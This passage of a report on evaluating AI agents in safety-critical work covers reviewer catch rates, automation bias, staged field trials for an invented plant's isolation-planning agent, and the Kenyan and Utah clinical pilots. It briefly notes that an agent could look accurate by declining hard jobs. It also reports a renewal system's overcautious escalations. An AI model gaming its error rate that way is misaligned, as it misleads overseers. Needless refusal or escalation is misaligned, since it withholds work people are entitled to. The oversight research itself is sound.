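Radpour treats a false alarm as a minor inconvenience and a missed hazard as a catastrophe. That is right for a single alarm, but LabSafety Bench did not penalise extra warnings, and GPT-4o-mini came top partly because it wrote longer lists of hazards. When the team limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o overtook it.

Suppose a human planner at the invented plant gets 1 plan in 100 wrong, and a checking agent flags 80% of the wrong plans and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 99 correct ones, so about 1 alarm in 13 is real. Checking every alarm at 15 minutes each takes about 27 hours, which is worth spending to catch eight dangerous plans, provided that people keep checking.

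Planners may not act on every alarm. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on people's use of automation that links false alarms to disuse, where people stop paying attention to an aid. If the planners ignore half the alarms, the agent's effective detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and six wrong plans get through instead of two. A warning that nobody acted on should therefore count as a miss when calculating p₂.

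### When the agent plans and a person approves

The isolation agent has the opposite job, writing plans for an engineer to approve. If a share e of its plans is wrong and the engineer catches a share c of those, then a share e(1 − c) of all plans reaches the crew with errors. If the agent gets 1% of plans wrong, an engineer who catches 90% of the wrong plans lets through 0.1% of all plans with errors, and one who catches half lets through 0.5%.

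This calculation holds whether or not the agent's and the engineer's errors are independent, as long as c is the catch rate on the agent's own errors. An engineer's record of catching human planners' mistakes may be a poor guide to c. If one in five of the agent's errors comes from a pipe missing from the drawing, as in the limiter example, an engineer who works from the same drawing will miss those errors. Even if the engineer catches 90% of the others, c is only 72%, and 0.28% of all plans are faulty and get through.

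The plant should measure the catch rate directly instead of relying on correlation, because the same value of ρ can correspond to very different catch rates. In the earlier pair, with miss rates of 10% and 20%, ρ = 0.3 still left a useful second check. If the engineer working alone would get 10% of plans wrong and the agent gets 1% wrong, the same ρ would mean that the engineer goes wrong on practically every plan where the agent does.

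A reviewer can also introduce errors. If 1% of an agent's plans are dangerous and the engineer reviewing them catches 90% of those, 0.1% of all plans remain dangerous. If the engineer also turns 1 correct plan in 1,000 into a dangerous one, that rate roughly doubles to 0.2%.

### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A catch rate near 90% is possible. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. But with so many errors in the drafts, the reviewers had good reason to read closely. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A dangerous isolation plan is typically one that leaves out a valve.

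Experiments with deliberately wrong advice have found much lower rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. So an expert reviewer might realistically catch only half of the agent's errors.

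People trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from mid-2025 in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in using and criticising LLMs diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the group with error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether either group did better than it would have done unaided.

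Visible evidence can make wrong advice more persuasive. In the dermatology experiment, physicians sometimes started with the right answer and then received wrong advice from the tool. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the advice in the cited sources, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the difference. The result is still a concern for an isolation agent that attaches a piece of the drawing to every valve it lists, because the attachments would show the engineer that each listed valve exists but would not reveal a valve missing from the list.

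Some changes to how people review a model's output can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of ratings by three other models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The plant could also have other models rate each plan, though any gap in the drawing would affect their ratings too.

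Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer, which reduces over-reliance, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. The engineer would list the energy sources before opening the agent's plan. This takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, and it isn't a complete cure, since the dermatologists also committed to an answer first.

All these catch rates come from tests in which errors were common. The dermatology tool was wrong in about one decision in eight, the mammogram suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and the recommendations in the two ChatGPT trials in half of cases. If the isolation agent errs in 1% of plans, an engineer who reviews ten a day will see a wrong one about once every two working weeks. Radpour's argument rests partly on research showing that people's attention declines over long periods of monitoring, which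 should also apply to people monitoring an agent. The catch rate at the plant could be lower than in the experiments for this reason. It could also be higher, because an engineer can go and inspect the pump, which isn't possible with a written case.

### What to measure

The plant can measure its own catch rate by seeding errors, which means mixing plans with known faults into the real ones. The faults should resemble the agent's own past mistakes, including missing valves. Separate software has to stop a seeded plan from reaching the crew even if the reviewer approves it. With one seeded plan for every 50 real ones, a plant that handles 2,000 plans a year gets 40 results a year. If the reviewers catch 29 in a row, which would take about nine months, the plant can be 95% confident that the catch rate is at least 90%.

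Seeding also raises the share of wrong plans, here from 1% to about 3%, and reviewers who know about it may read more carefully. The extra care is welcome, but the measured rate may not last if the seeding stops, so a plant should keep seeding for as long as it relies on that rate.

Evaluators should also count unjustified overrides, where the person rejects or changes something the agent got right. In the dermatology experiment, physicians did not adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 decisions where they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Agreement between person and agent, such as physicians' agreement in Utah's trial of prescription renewals, can't replace these counts, because a reviewer who approves everything always agrees.

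Review time matters because too little of it makes the approval a formality and too much cancels the benefit. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that real pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients did not consistently save time, and that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts.

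The average time also hides the busiest days. If 60 plans arrive in one eight-hour shift during a maintenance shutdown, a single engineer has eight minutes for each. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts given AI advice did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often under time pressure, but their errors appeared to be larger when they did switch. The plant should therefore measure catch rates at peak workload. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work, so rejecting a plan should take no more clicks than approving it.

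The plant also has to know what happens when the agent stops working. If the supplier's service fails during a shutdown and leaves 30 plans half finished, the planners have to work out which valves the agent had already assessed, then complete the plans by hand, perhaps after months without practice. A drill can measure how long this takes and how many errors the plans contain, and the plant can compare both with the planners' record from before the plant used the agent. It should repeat the drill after six months, since skills may fade slowly.

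To find out whether the pair is better than either member, the plant also needs results for the person alone and the agent alone on the same jobs. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians working with AI outperformed physicians with conventional resources, but the trial did not show that the pair outperformed the AI alone. The result can also depend on the person's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, LLM suggestions helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. A test with the plant's most senior engineers would therefore be weak evidence of how well the night shift would work with the agent.

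### How much current agents depend on people

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or pilot use. Among the surveyed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Human checking was the most common way to evaluate the agents, and 74% of those who answered that question used it. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of tasks with expected answers, and relied on methods such as user feedback and comparing versions in live use.

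The teams limited their agents in other ways too. Sixteen of the 20 used workflows that people had laid out in advance, and some let an agent read live systems but not change them. One agent that investigated software incidents could only write reports for engineers. Pan and colleagues think this kind of human involvement may persist as a deliberate design choice even as models improve.

The figures are self-reported, come partly from the researchers' own professional networks, and date from April to November 2025. Finance, technology and corporate services dominate the sample. Practice may have changed since then, and the researchers warn against reading the numbers as fixed rates. But the survey is good evidence that the successes companies reported with agents in 2025 usually came from agents and people working together.

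### Taking the reviewer away

A good record under full review doesn't show how the agent would perform without review. Suppose 0.1% of approved plans at the invented plant turn out to be dangerous. That rate could come from an agent that errs in 0.2% of plans with a reviewer who catches half, one that errs in 1% with a reviewer who catches 90%, or one that errs in 10% with a reviewer who catches 99%. Without the reviewer, the rate of dangerous plans would rise to 0.2%, 1% or 10%.

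A log of reviewers' corrections helps estimate how often an agent proposes dangerous plans, but only if the reviewers' catch rate is known. Suppose reviewers at a plant corrected 27 dangerous plans out of 3,000. If they catch 90% of dangerous plans, the agent made about 30, or 1%. If they catch half, it made about 54, or 1.8%. The plant may never find out about the ones they missed, because most of those might not hurt anyone.

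Reviewing a sample of an agent's plans is useful for noticing that the agent has got worse, but it protects the crew little more than no review. If an engineer checks one plan in twenty and catches 90% of the errors in those, the check stops only 4.5% of the agent's errors. If the agent makes a dangerous error in 1% of plans, the rate of dangerous plans reaching the crew is 0.1% under full review and about 0.96% under sampled review.

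Even a complete log of an agent's errors can understate the risk of running it without supervision, because reviewers change the conditions in which the agent works. They may clarify a vague work order before the agent sees it, or correct an early mistake before later steps depend on it. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 step in 100, independently, and a person checks and repairs its work after every ten steps. About 10% of these ten-step stretches contain a mistake, and each new stretch starts free of earlier mistakes. If the agent runs alone for 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake.

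## How should a realistic field trial be designed?

A plant that wants to give an agent more authority needs to know how the agent performs with less supervision, but removing the supervision could kill somebody. The plant can run a field trial that raises the agent's authority in stages, using the results of each stage to decide whether to start the next. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts that identified a need for controlled pilots and monitored trials with real users, but it doesn't set out a design.

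The most detailed guidance comes from medicine. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, present DECIDE-AI, a checklist for small, early trials in which an AI system's output affects real patients. It has 27 items, developed with the help of 151 experts from 18 countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two companion guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol that researchers write before a trial and CONSORT-AI for the report they write afterwards. A newer checklist for studies of LLMs, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), adds items on the model, the prompts and the control of randomness.

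All of these cover what researchers should report, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following their checklist doesn't make a study sound. The most useful source on design is *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, in which Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) review trial designs for models that produce risk scores. They consider their framework necessary but insufficient for LLMs, partly because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time.

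### Decisions to make before the trial starts

Plant A, an invented example, wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its agent's plans are wrong before review, for planned pump maintenance with recently verified drawings. Staff should decide whether a job qualifies from the work order alone, before the agent runs. If they can drop awkward jobs after seeing the agent's plan, the failure rate will look lower than it is. The plant should also count jobs for which the agent produced no plan or produced one too late, because an agent can avoid wrong plans by declining every hard job.

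The plant then freezes the model, harness, instructions, tools and settings. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to require the supplier to keep that exact model available, and the plant can rerun a fixed set of old jobs every week to catch unannounced changes. The DECIDE-AI experts disagreed about whether a system should change during an early trial. Some authors think changes make the results impossible to interpret, while others value them as a chance to adapt the system to its users. The plant could allow changes as long as it restarts the count of plans after each one.

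Vasey and colleagues treat a comparison group as optional at this stage because small trials rarely have enough cases to show which group did better. Suppose human planners get 1% of plans wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong. A trial would need about 4,700 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a silent trial, the planner and the agent both plan every job, so 4,700 jobs would be enough in total. That is still more than two years' work at the invented plant.

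Testing the claim of 1 in 1,000 doesn't require a comparator, but the plant should still measure its present error rate, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent makes the crew safer. It should compare the agent with planners on an ordinary working day. Fosset and colleagues criticise comparisons between AI and clinicians that leave out the time pressure of real clinical work.

Injuries are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare to count in a trial. If one isolation in 50,000 injures somebody, a plant with 2,000 isolations a year will average one injury every 25 years. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure a proximal outcome, an earlier event that correlates with the final one. At the plant, that event would be a wrong isolation plan.

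A process measure like this can mislead if its link to harm changes. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay just as accurate but stop helping patients because clinicians no longer act on its alerts. The plant should therefore record what happens to each wrong plan. Suppose the agent writes 2,000 plans a year and gets 1% wrong, the approving engineer catches 90% of the wrong plans, and the crew's own test catches 90% of the rest. In a typical year the engineer will catch 18 wrong plans and the crew about two, and a live joint will get past everybody about once in five years. The catches are near misses, and the plant can use them to check whether the safeguards are working long before an accident.

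For each near miss, the record should state who noticed the error, when, and whether a planned check found it. If the error was caught only because a mechanic happened to notice a warm pipe, the safeguards had already failed. A fall in reported near misses can also mean that people have stopped reporting them, so the plant needs a separate count of wrong plans.

The judges who make that count should be engineers with no stake in the result, and they shouldn't know whether a person or the agent wrote each plan. Software can put every plan into the same format to help hide its author, and the plant can test the blinding by asking the judges to guess who wrote each one. If half the plans are the agent's and the judges guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. The judges should also trace the pipework on site for a random tenth of the jobs, to catch pipes missing from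 the drawings.

Judges also make mistakes, and seeded plans can show how often. If the judges miss one wrong plan in five, 3,000 plans without a detected error support a failure rate of 1.25 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

Defence testing is stricter about keeping the judges' material away from developers. The US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024) requires an independent test set that shares no cases with the training data, allows for erroneous inputs, and is never given to the developers. The manual excludes generative AI because test procedures for it were not yet mature, but this rule is easy to apply to it. Next month's work orders are a natural independent set because nobody has seen them. Once the supplier has used the judges' verdicts on those jobs to build a new version, they are no longer an independent test of that version.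 The manual also requires testers to evaluate people and machine as a team, including how often the system does things nobody asked it to do.

The plant can randomise whole crews rather than single jobs, because engineers who did some jobs with the agent and others without it would carry habits from one kind of job to the other. In a stepped-wedge trial, every crew starts without the agent and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. Analysts compare each crew with its own past and with crews that haven't switched yet, so they don't mistake the effect of a busy maintenance season for an effect of the agent. Fosset and colleagues describe a stepped-wedge trial in which mortality predictions combined with prompts to clinicians led to more conversations with high-risk cancer patients about the goals of their care.

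A single plant has too few crews for a stepped wedge to work well. Four crews can switch in only 24 different orders, so a test based on the order alone would produce even the most favourable result by chance one time in 24. Plans from the same crew also resemble each other. If the correlation between them is just 0.01, an average over 2,000 plans from four crews is about as informative as one over 334 independent plans. A stepped wedge suits a company with a dozen plants better, though a single plant could use one to detect a large change, such as a doubling of review time.

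### What each stage reveals and hides

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Errors on live work orders, missing documents, late plans, jobs outside the context | How people react to the agent, and how its actions change later jobs |
| Advice | Whether planners use the agent's list, ignore it or copy its mistakes | How well an engineer checks a plan that nobody else has written |
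| Approval of each plan | Reviewers' catch rate and speed, and practical problems such as seized valves | What happens when nobody reads the plan before the crew does |
| Sampled review | Whether work orders get sloppier and crews check more or less carefully | Rare errors, because engineers see so few plans |
| Unreviewed action within limits | Whether the limits hold, and whether unsuitable jobs slip inside them | Errors that nobody notices |

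The silent stage covers practical problems as well as accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* includes delays, missing data and the frequency of unsupported patients among the things to measure. Such problems can make an accurate system fail. Fosset and colleagues describe an eye-screening model that matched specialists on past data but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out.

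A silent trial can't show how the agent's own actions affect its later inputs. The isolation agent reads the permit register, and during a silent trial people write every entry. Once the agent issues certificates, it also reads its own entries. If it wrongly records a line as isolated on Monday, it may rely on that record on Tuesday. Fosset and colleagues describe a medical case in which a sepsis alert prompts early treatment, the patients recover, and a model retrained on the results underestimates the risk to such patients.

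The advice stage adds people, whose behaviour changes with practice. Vasey and colleagues expect users to adjust their trust as they gain experience, which they consider important for deciding when a comparative trial should start collecting data. They left trust off the checklist because there is no accepted way to measure it. The plant can instead record behaviour, such as how often and why each planner departs from the agent's list, and analyse everyone's first month separately from later data.

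### A trial plan for the invented plant

The trial plan below assumes 2,000 qualifying jobs a year and one frozen version of the agent throughout. Software saves the agent's first plan for every job before anyone can edit it, so plans from every stage count towards the claim. The blinded judges check each of the agent's plans before work starts and can stop the job.

| Stage | Plans | What permits the next level | What pauses or ends the stage |
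|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 500 (3 months) | At most 4 wrong plans, and the agent has passed its stress tests | A fifth wrong plan |
| Advice | 500 (3 months) | At most 4 wrong agent plans out of 1,000 so far, and at most 10 wrong final plans from the planners | A fifth wrong agent plan, or an eleventh from the planners |
| Approval of each plan | 3,740 (22 months) | At most 1 wrong agent plan out of 4,740, and reviewers miss at most 2 of about 75 seeded plans | The judges find a wrong plan that an engineer approved |
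| Sampled review | 1,000 (6 months) | Still at most 1 wrong agent plan, crews test every isolation, and work orders are as complete as before | A second wrong agent plan, or a job without a crew test |
| Unreviewed, single cold-water pumps only | 12 months, then a new decision | Not applicable | Any wrong plan, or any job outside the limits |

Each limit on wrong plans comes from a confidence bound. Four wrong plans in 500 support a failure rate below 2%, and four in 1,000 support a rate below 1%. An agent that gets 1 plan in 200 wrong would pass the first gate about 89% of the time, and one that gets 1 in 50 wrong would pass about 3% of the time. These limits are loose, but they are acceptable while a planner still writes the final plan.

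The third gate is much stricter because sampled review stops few of the agent's errors. The agent has to meet the full claim of 1 in 1,000 before sampled review begins, and it has to be far better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. An agent that gets 1 plan in 10,000 wrong would pass, with at most one wrong plan, 92% of the time, but one that gets 1 in 2,000 wrong would pass only about 32% of the time. An agent with two to four wrong plans can go on advising or writing plans for approval, but that version can't move on to sampled review. The earlier gates don't weaken the 95% confidence, because they can end the trial early but can't pass the agent on the final claim.

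These numbers are correct only if the judges catch every error. If seeded plans show that they miss 5%, the third gate needs about 250 more plans.

The limit of ten on the planners' own errors can reliably detect only a large rise in their error rate. If they normally get 1% of plans wrong, they will make about five errors in 500 plans and stay within the limit about 99% of the time. If the agent's advice tripled their error rate, they would exceed the limit about 88% of the time.

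Before the agent leaves the silent stage, the plant should also test it on inputs that may not come up in three months of ordinary work. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* requires documented stress tests at this point, for example with scans distorted by metal implants. The plant could test the agent with unreadable drawings and unfamiliar types of pump.

During sampled review, the ordinary engineers read one plan in twenty, so they check only 50 plans in six months, far too few to support the claim. The judges therefore keep checking every plan in the background. The plant can then see how planners and crews behave when there is less review, while someone can still stop a dangerous job.

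The last stage is the only one in which some plans go unchecked, so the plant limits it to jobs on single cold-water pumps. If these make up 15% of all jobs, the trial would have covered about 860 of them by then. Even with no errors, that would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most 3.5 in 1,000. To claim 1 in 1,000 for this group, the plant has to assume that the agent does at least as well on these simple jobs as it does on average across all jobs. That is likely, but the motor on a cold-water pump can still kill somebody if the plan names the wrong breaker.

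### Pausing and restarting

Use of the agent should stop at once if anyone is injured, a hazardous substance is released or a live joint is opened on a job that it planned. A shift supervisor should be able to pause the agent without asking anyone. Restarting it should require approval from a group that includes an independent engineer, a statistician and a member of the maintenance crews, so that it isn't restarted just because of pressure to finish a shutdown.

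Fosset and colleagues also suggest pausing a system for only part of its work. In their sepsis example, software turns off the alerts for patients aged 70 and over when predictions for that group become unreliable. Engineers recalibrate the model, run it silently for seven days, and then turn the alerts back on. The plant could likewise suspend the agent on steam-heated lines after an error there. But it must not remove that error from the count and declare the agent safe for everything else, because almost any agent can get a clean record if the plant drops each category in which it fails.

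A seven-day silent test at the plant would also be far too short. It would cover about 38 plans, and even if the repaired agent got all of them right, its true error rate could still be 7.5%.

### Cost, speed and risk

Such a trial is expensive. If a judge needs an hour for each plan and a second judge rechecks one in ten, reaching the third gate would take about 5,200 hours, or just over three years of one engineer's time. Tabassi and colleagues note that the cost of evaluation limits who can do it. But the first two gates need only about 1,100 hours, or eight months, and after them the agent is writing plans for approval. A single plant may reasonably stop there and keep reviewing every plan, since sampled review might never save as much work as it takes to justify. A company with many similar plants has more to gain from continuing to the third gate.

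Time is the more serious problem, because the supplier will probably have released several newer models by the third gate, at 28 months. Fosset and colleagues propose adaptive platform trials, which run under one lasting protocol. New versions join as extra arms and old ones leave under rules that the researchers set in advance. At the plant, a new version could run silently while the current one does the work, and the same judges could grade both.

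This saves the cost of setting up a new trial, but each version still needs its own record. A plant that changes its model every six months would collect about 1,000 live plans per version, enough at best to show that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Rerunning archived jobs would help, but wouldn't show how people respond to the new version. The plant may have to choose between the newest model with full review and an older one whose record justifies giving it more authority.

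The trial also exposes people to some risk, but so does current practice. Fosset and colleagues argue that an AI tool doesn't have to be perfect if it improves on existing care, which often lacks rigorous evaluation. For the plant, this argument depends on the human baseline from the silent stage. Five wrong human plans in 500 would be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the plant would know only roughly what error rate the agent had to beat.

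Even the silent stage raises an ethical problem, because the judges may discover that the human planner's plan is the dangerous one. Keeping the data clean doesn't justify letting a crew open a live pipe, so the judges check plans before work starts and can stop a job. They should record each time they stop a dangerous plan, since it shows what the agent might have prevented.

Vasey and colleagues concluded that users of an AI system are study participants and might reasonably be asked for consent. At the plant, the mechanics bear most of the risk although they never use the agent. The plant should tell them which jobs are part of the trial and let any mechanic stop a job without penalty.

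## What have field trials in hazardous work found?

Researchers have twice tested AI Consult, an LLM tool that checks clinicians' work, at Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The second test was a randomised trial. The tool only gives advice, so the tests measured how clinicians perform with its help rather than how an agent performs alone.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most of Penda's patients. When an officer finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes written so far to GPT-4o, an LLM. The model returns a green, yellow or red rating with a reason and a suggested action. The officer can ignore a yellow rating but must acknowledge a red one before continuing, and decides what to do in every case.

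*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the work went into the harness, the software around the model. An earlier version gave feedback only when a clinical officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Testers also found that closing one red alert set off another check, which could produce another red alert. A test of GPT-4o on written cases would not have revealed any of these problems.

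The first study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, with the tool switched on for about half the clinicians. Independent physicians who rated the records found that clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

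Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and ten for Penda. The use of independent raters reduces concern about this conflict of interest, but they could judge only what the clinician had written down. A tool that prompts fuller notes can therefore make care look better than it is. Korom and colleagues also had LLMs rate the visits, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 22% drop in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A plant that used a language model to grade its field trial might overstate the benefit in the same way.

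In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped patients. They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients so that habits learned with the tool would not affect the comparison group.

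The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two members of a panel of six family physicians then judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

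Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = 0.13). A ratio below 1 means that, after adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the tool. If the tool made no difference, chance would produce an adjusted ratio at least this far from 1 about 13% of the time.

The raw percentages are slightly worse with the tool, but the ratio adjusted for clinic and officer points towards a benefit. This is probably because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 24 patients without the tool and 329 with it, while another contributed 585 without it and 90 with it. If failures are more common at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients were treated. Adjusting is a sensible way to try to remove that effect,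 but a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak support for a benefit.

The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small benefit, no effect and a very small harm are all possible.

### Fewer errors with the same outcomes

The two studies' findings can both be correct. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or about 7 per 100. Since this was a relative reduction of 13%, the physicians who rated the records must have found a treatment error in roughly 55% of visits without the tool. Yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure. Evidently, most errors that raters find in records do not lead to a failure within two weeks, perhaps often because the patient would have recovered anyway.

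Even if treatment errors caused every failure and 13% fewer errors meant 13% fewer failures, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial designed like the Kenyan one would need about 128,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a fall from 2% to 1%, but the error figures from the first study gave little reason to expect a drop that large.

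Officers also often did not fully follow the advice. In a review of 1,000 visits with red alerts, they followed it fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The expert panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure. Penda's care was already better organised than care at many clinics.

Another possible explanation is that AI Consult improved the notes more than it improved the care. In 2,000 records that the panel checked, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a full note and a suitable treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria treatment or new diagnoses of hypertension. Those subgroups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements.

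### What the Kenyan results say about safety

During the trial there were 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. The paper's abstract concludes that the tool "was safe", but its discussion says that the trial could not detect rare severe harms and did not establish that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

Reviewers attributed no harm to the tool among 4,693 patients. If those patients were independent, the zero-failure formula would give an upper limit of about 1 serious harm in 1,560 visits. Patients of the same officer are not independent, and adjusting for this with the allowance in the trial's own sample-size calculation raises the limit to closer to 1 in 1,000. Even that limit assumes the reviewers recognised every harm the tool caused, which is difficult when a patient was already ill.

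The panel also rated the advice in those 1,000 red-alert visits and found 31 outputs somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, a total of 4.2%. Clinical officers decided whether to follow the advice, so these 42 outputs can't be counted as injuries. If an agent had acted on the same advice, about one action in 24 would have been at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. That rate applies only to visits the model had flagged as serious and to a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and newer models may do better. The trial supports offering advice to clinical officers who remain responsible for the decision, but not letting the tool prescribe.

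### Prescription renewals in Utah

Under a pilot in Utah, an AI system is due to be given more authority in stages. The system, run by the health technology company Doctronic, uses several AI agents to handle requests for prescription renewals. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

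This system is much closer to the invented isolation agent than AI Consult is, because it gathers information over several steps and its output can become an instruction that a pharmacist carries out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases.

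| Phase | Cases, as first agreed | What physicians review | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Acting after approval |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the event | Acting first, with full review afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Acting with sampled review |

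Utah later tightened the requirement for moving to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now has to reach 250 renewals separately, and the office still has to approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, enough renewals of allergy tablets could have qualified blood thinners for phase two.

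A test of 250 cases is still small, since even a perfect record would be consistent with a true error rate of 1.2%. The agreement lists matching physicians' decisions as a benchmark, but it doesn't say how often Doctronic has to match them. The Utah Department of Commerce describes a stricter arrangement for Legion Health, another company with a renewal pilot. Physicians have to agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

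### What the first five months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's results from its first five months, released in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system escalated the other 28% of requests, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

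Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend about 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would consider about 22 of those appropriate. About 87 of the 280 escalated requests would not have needed a physician. The unnecessary escalations are an inconvenience, but the 22 to 65 doubtful renewals would go straight to pharmacies if nobody reviewed them first.

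The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the renewals that the first accepted, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 86% of the recommendations. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's 98% threshold, though the two pilots cover different medicines and may count agreement differently.

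Both physicians also judged the renewal on the information that the AI had collected. If the system never asked about a fainting spell, both could agree with its recommendation and be wrong. An engineer who checks an isolation plan against a drawing with a missing pipe has the same problem. Slides from the State of Utah present the fact that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other as a good sign. That agreement is a fair test of whether the system reads a case as physicians do, but it can't show whether the case history was complete.

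Fierce Healthcare's report describes the sample as small and gives percentages without the number of cases. If reviewers had assessed 100 recommendations, a 91% agreement rate would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 96%.

Doctronic had a large part in producing the data, since its own physicians did the reviews and it reports to the state each month. The state has started an independent evaluation. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, says the company can tune the system to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. That might help patients, but the tuned system may also miss some cases that the current one correctly escalates, and the earlier results would no longer describe it. The agreement also provides for continual updates, so 250 cases may not all come from the same version.

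### The licensing board's objection

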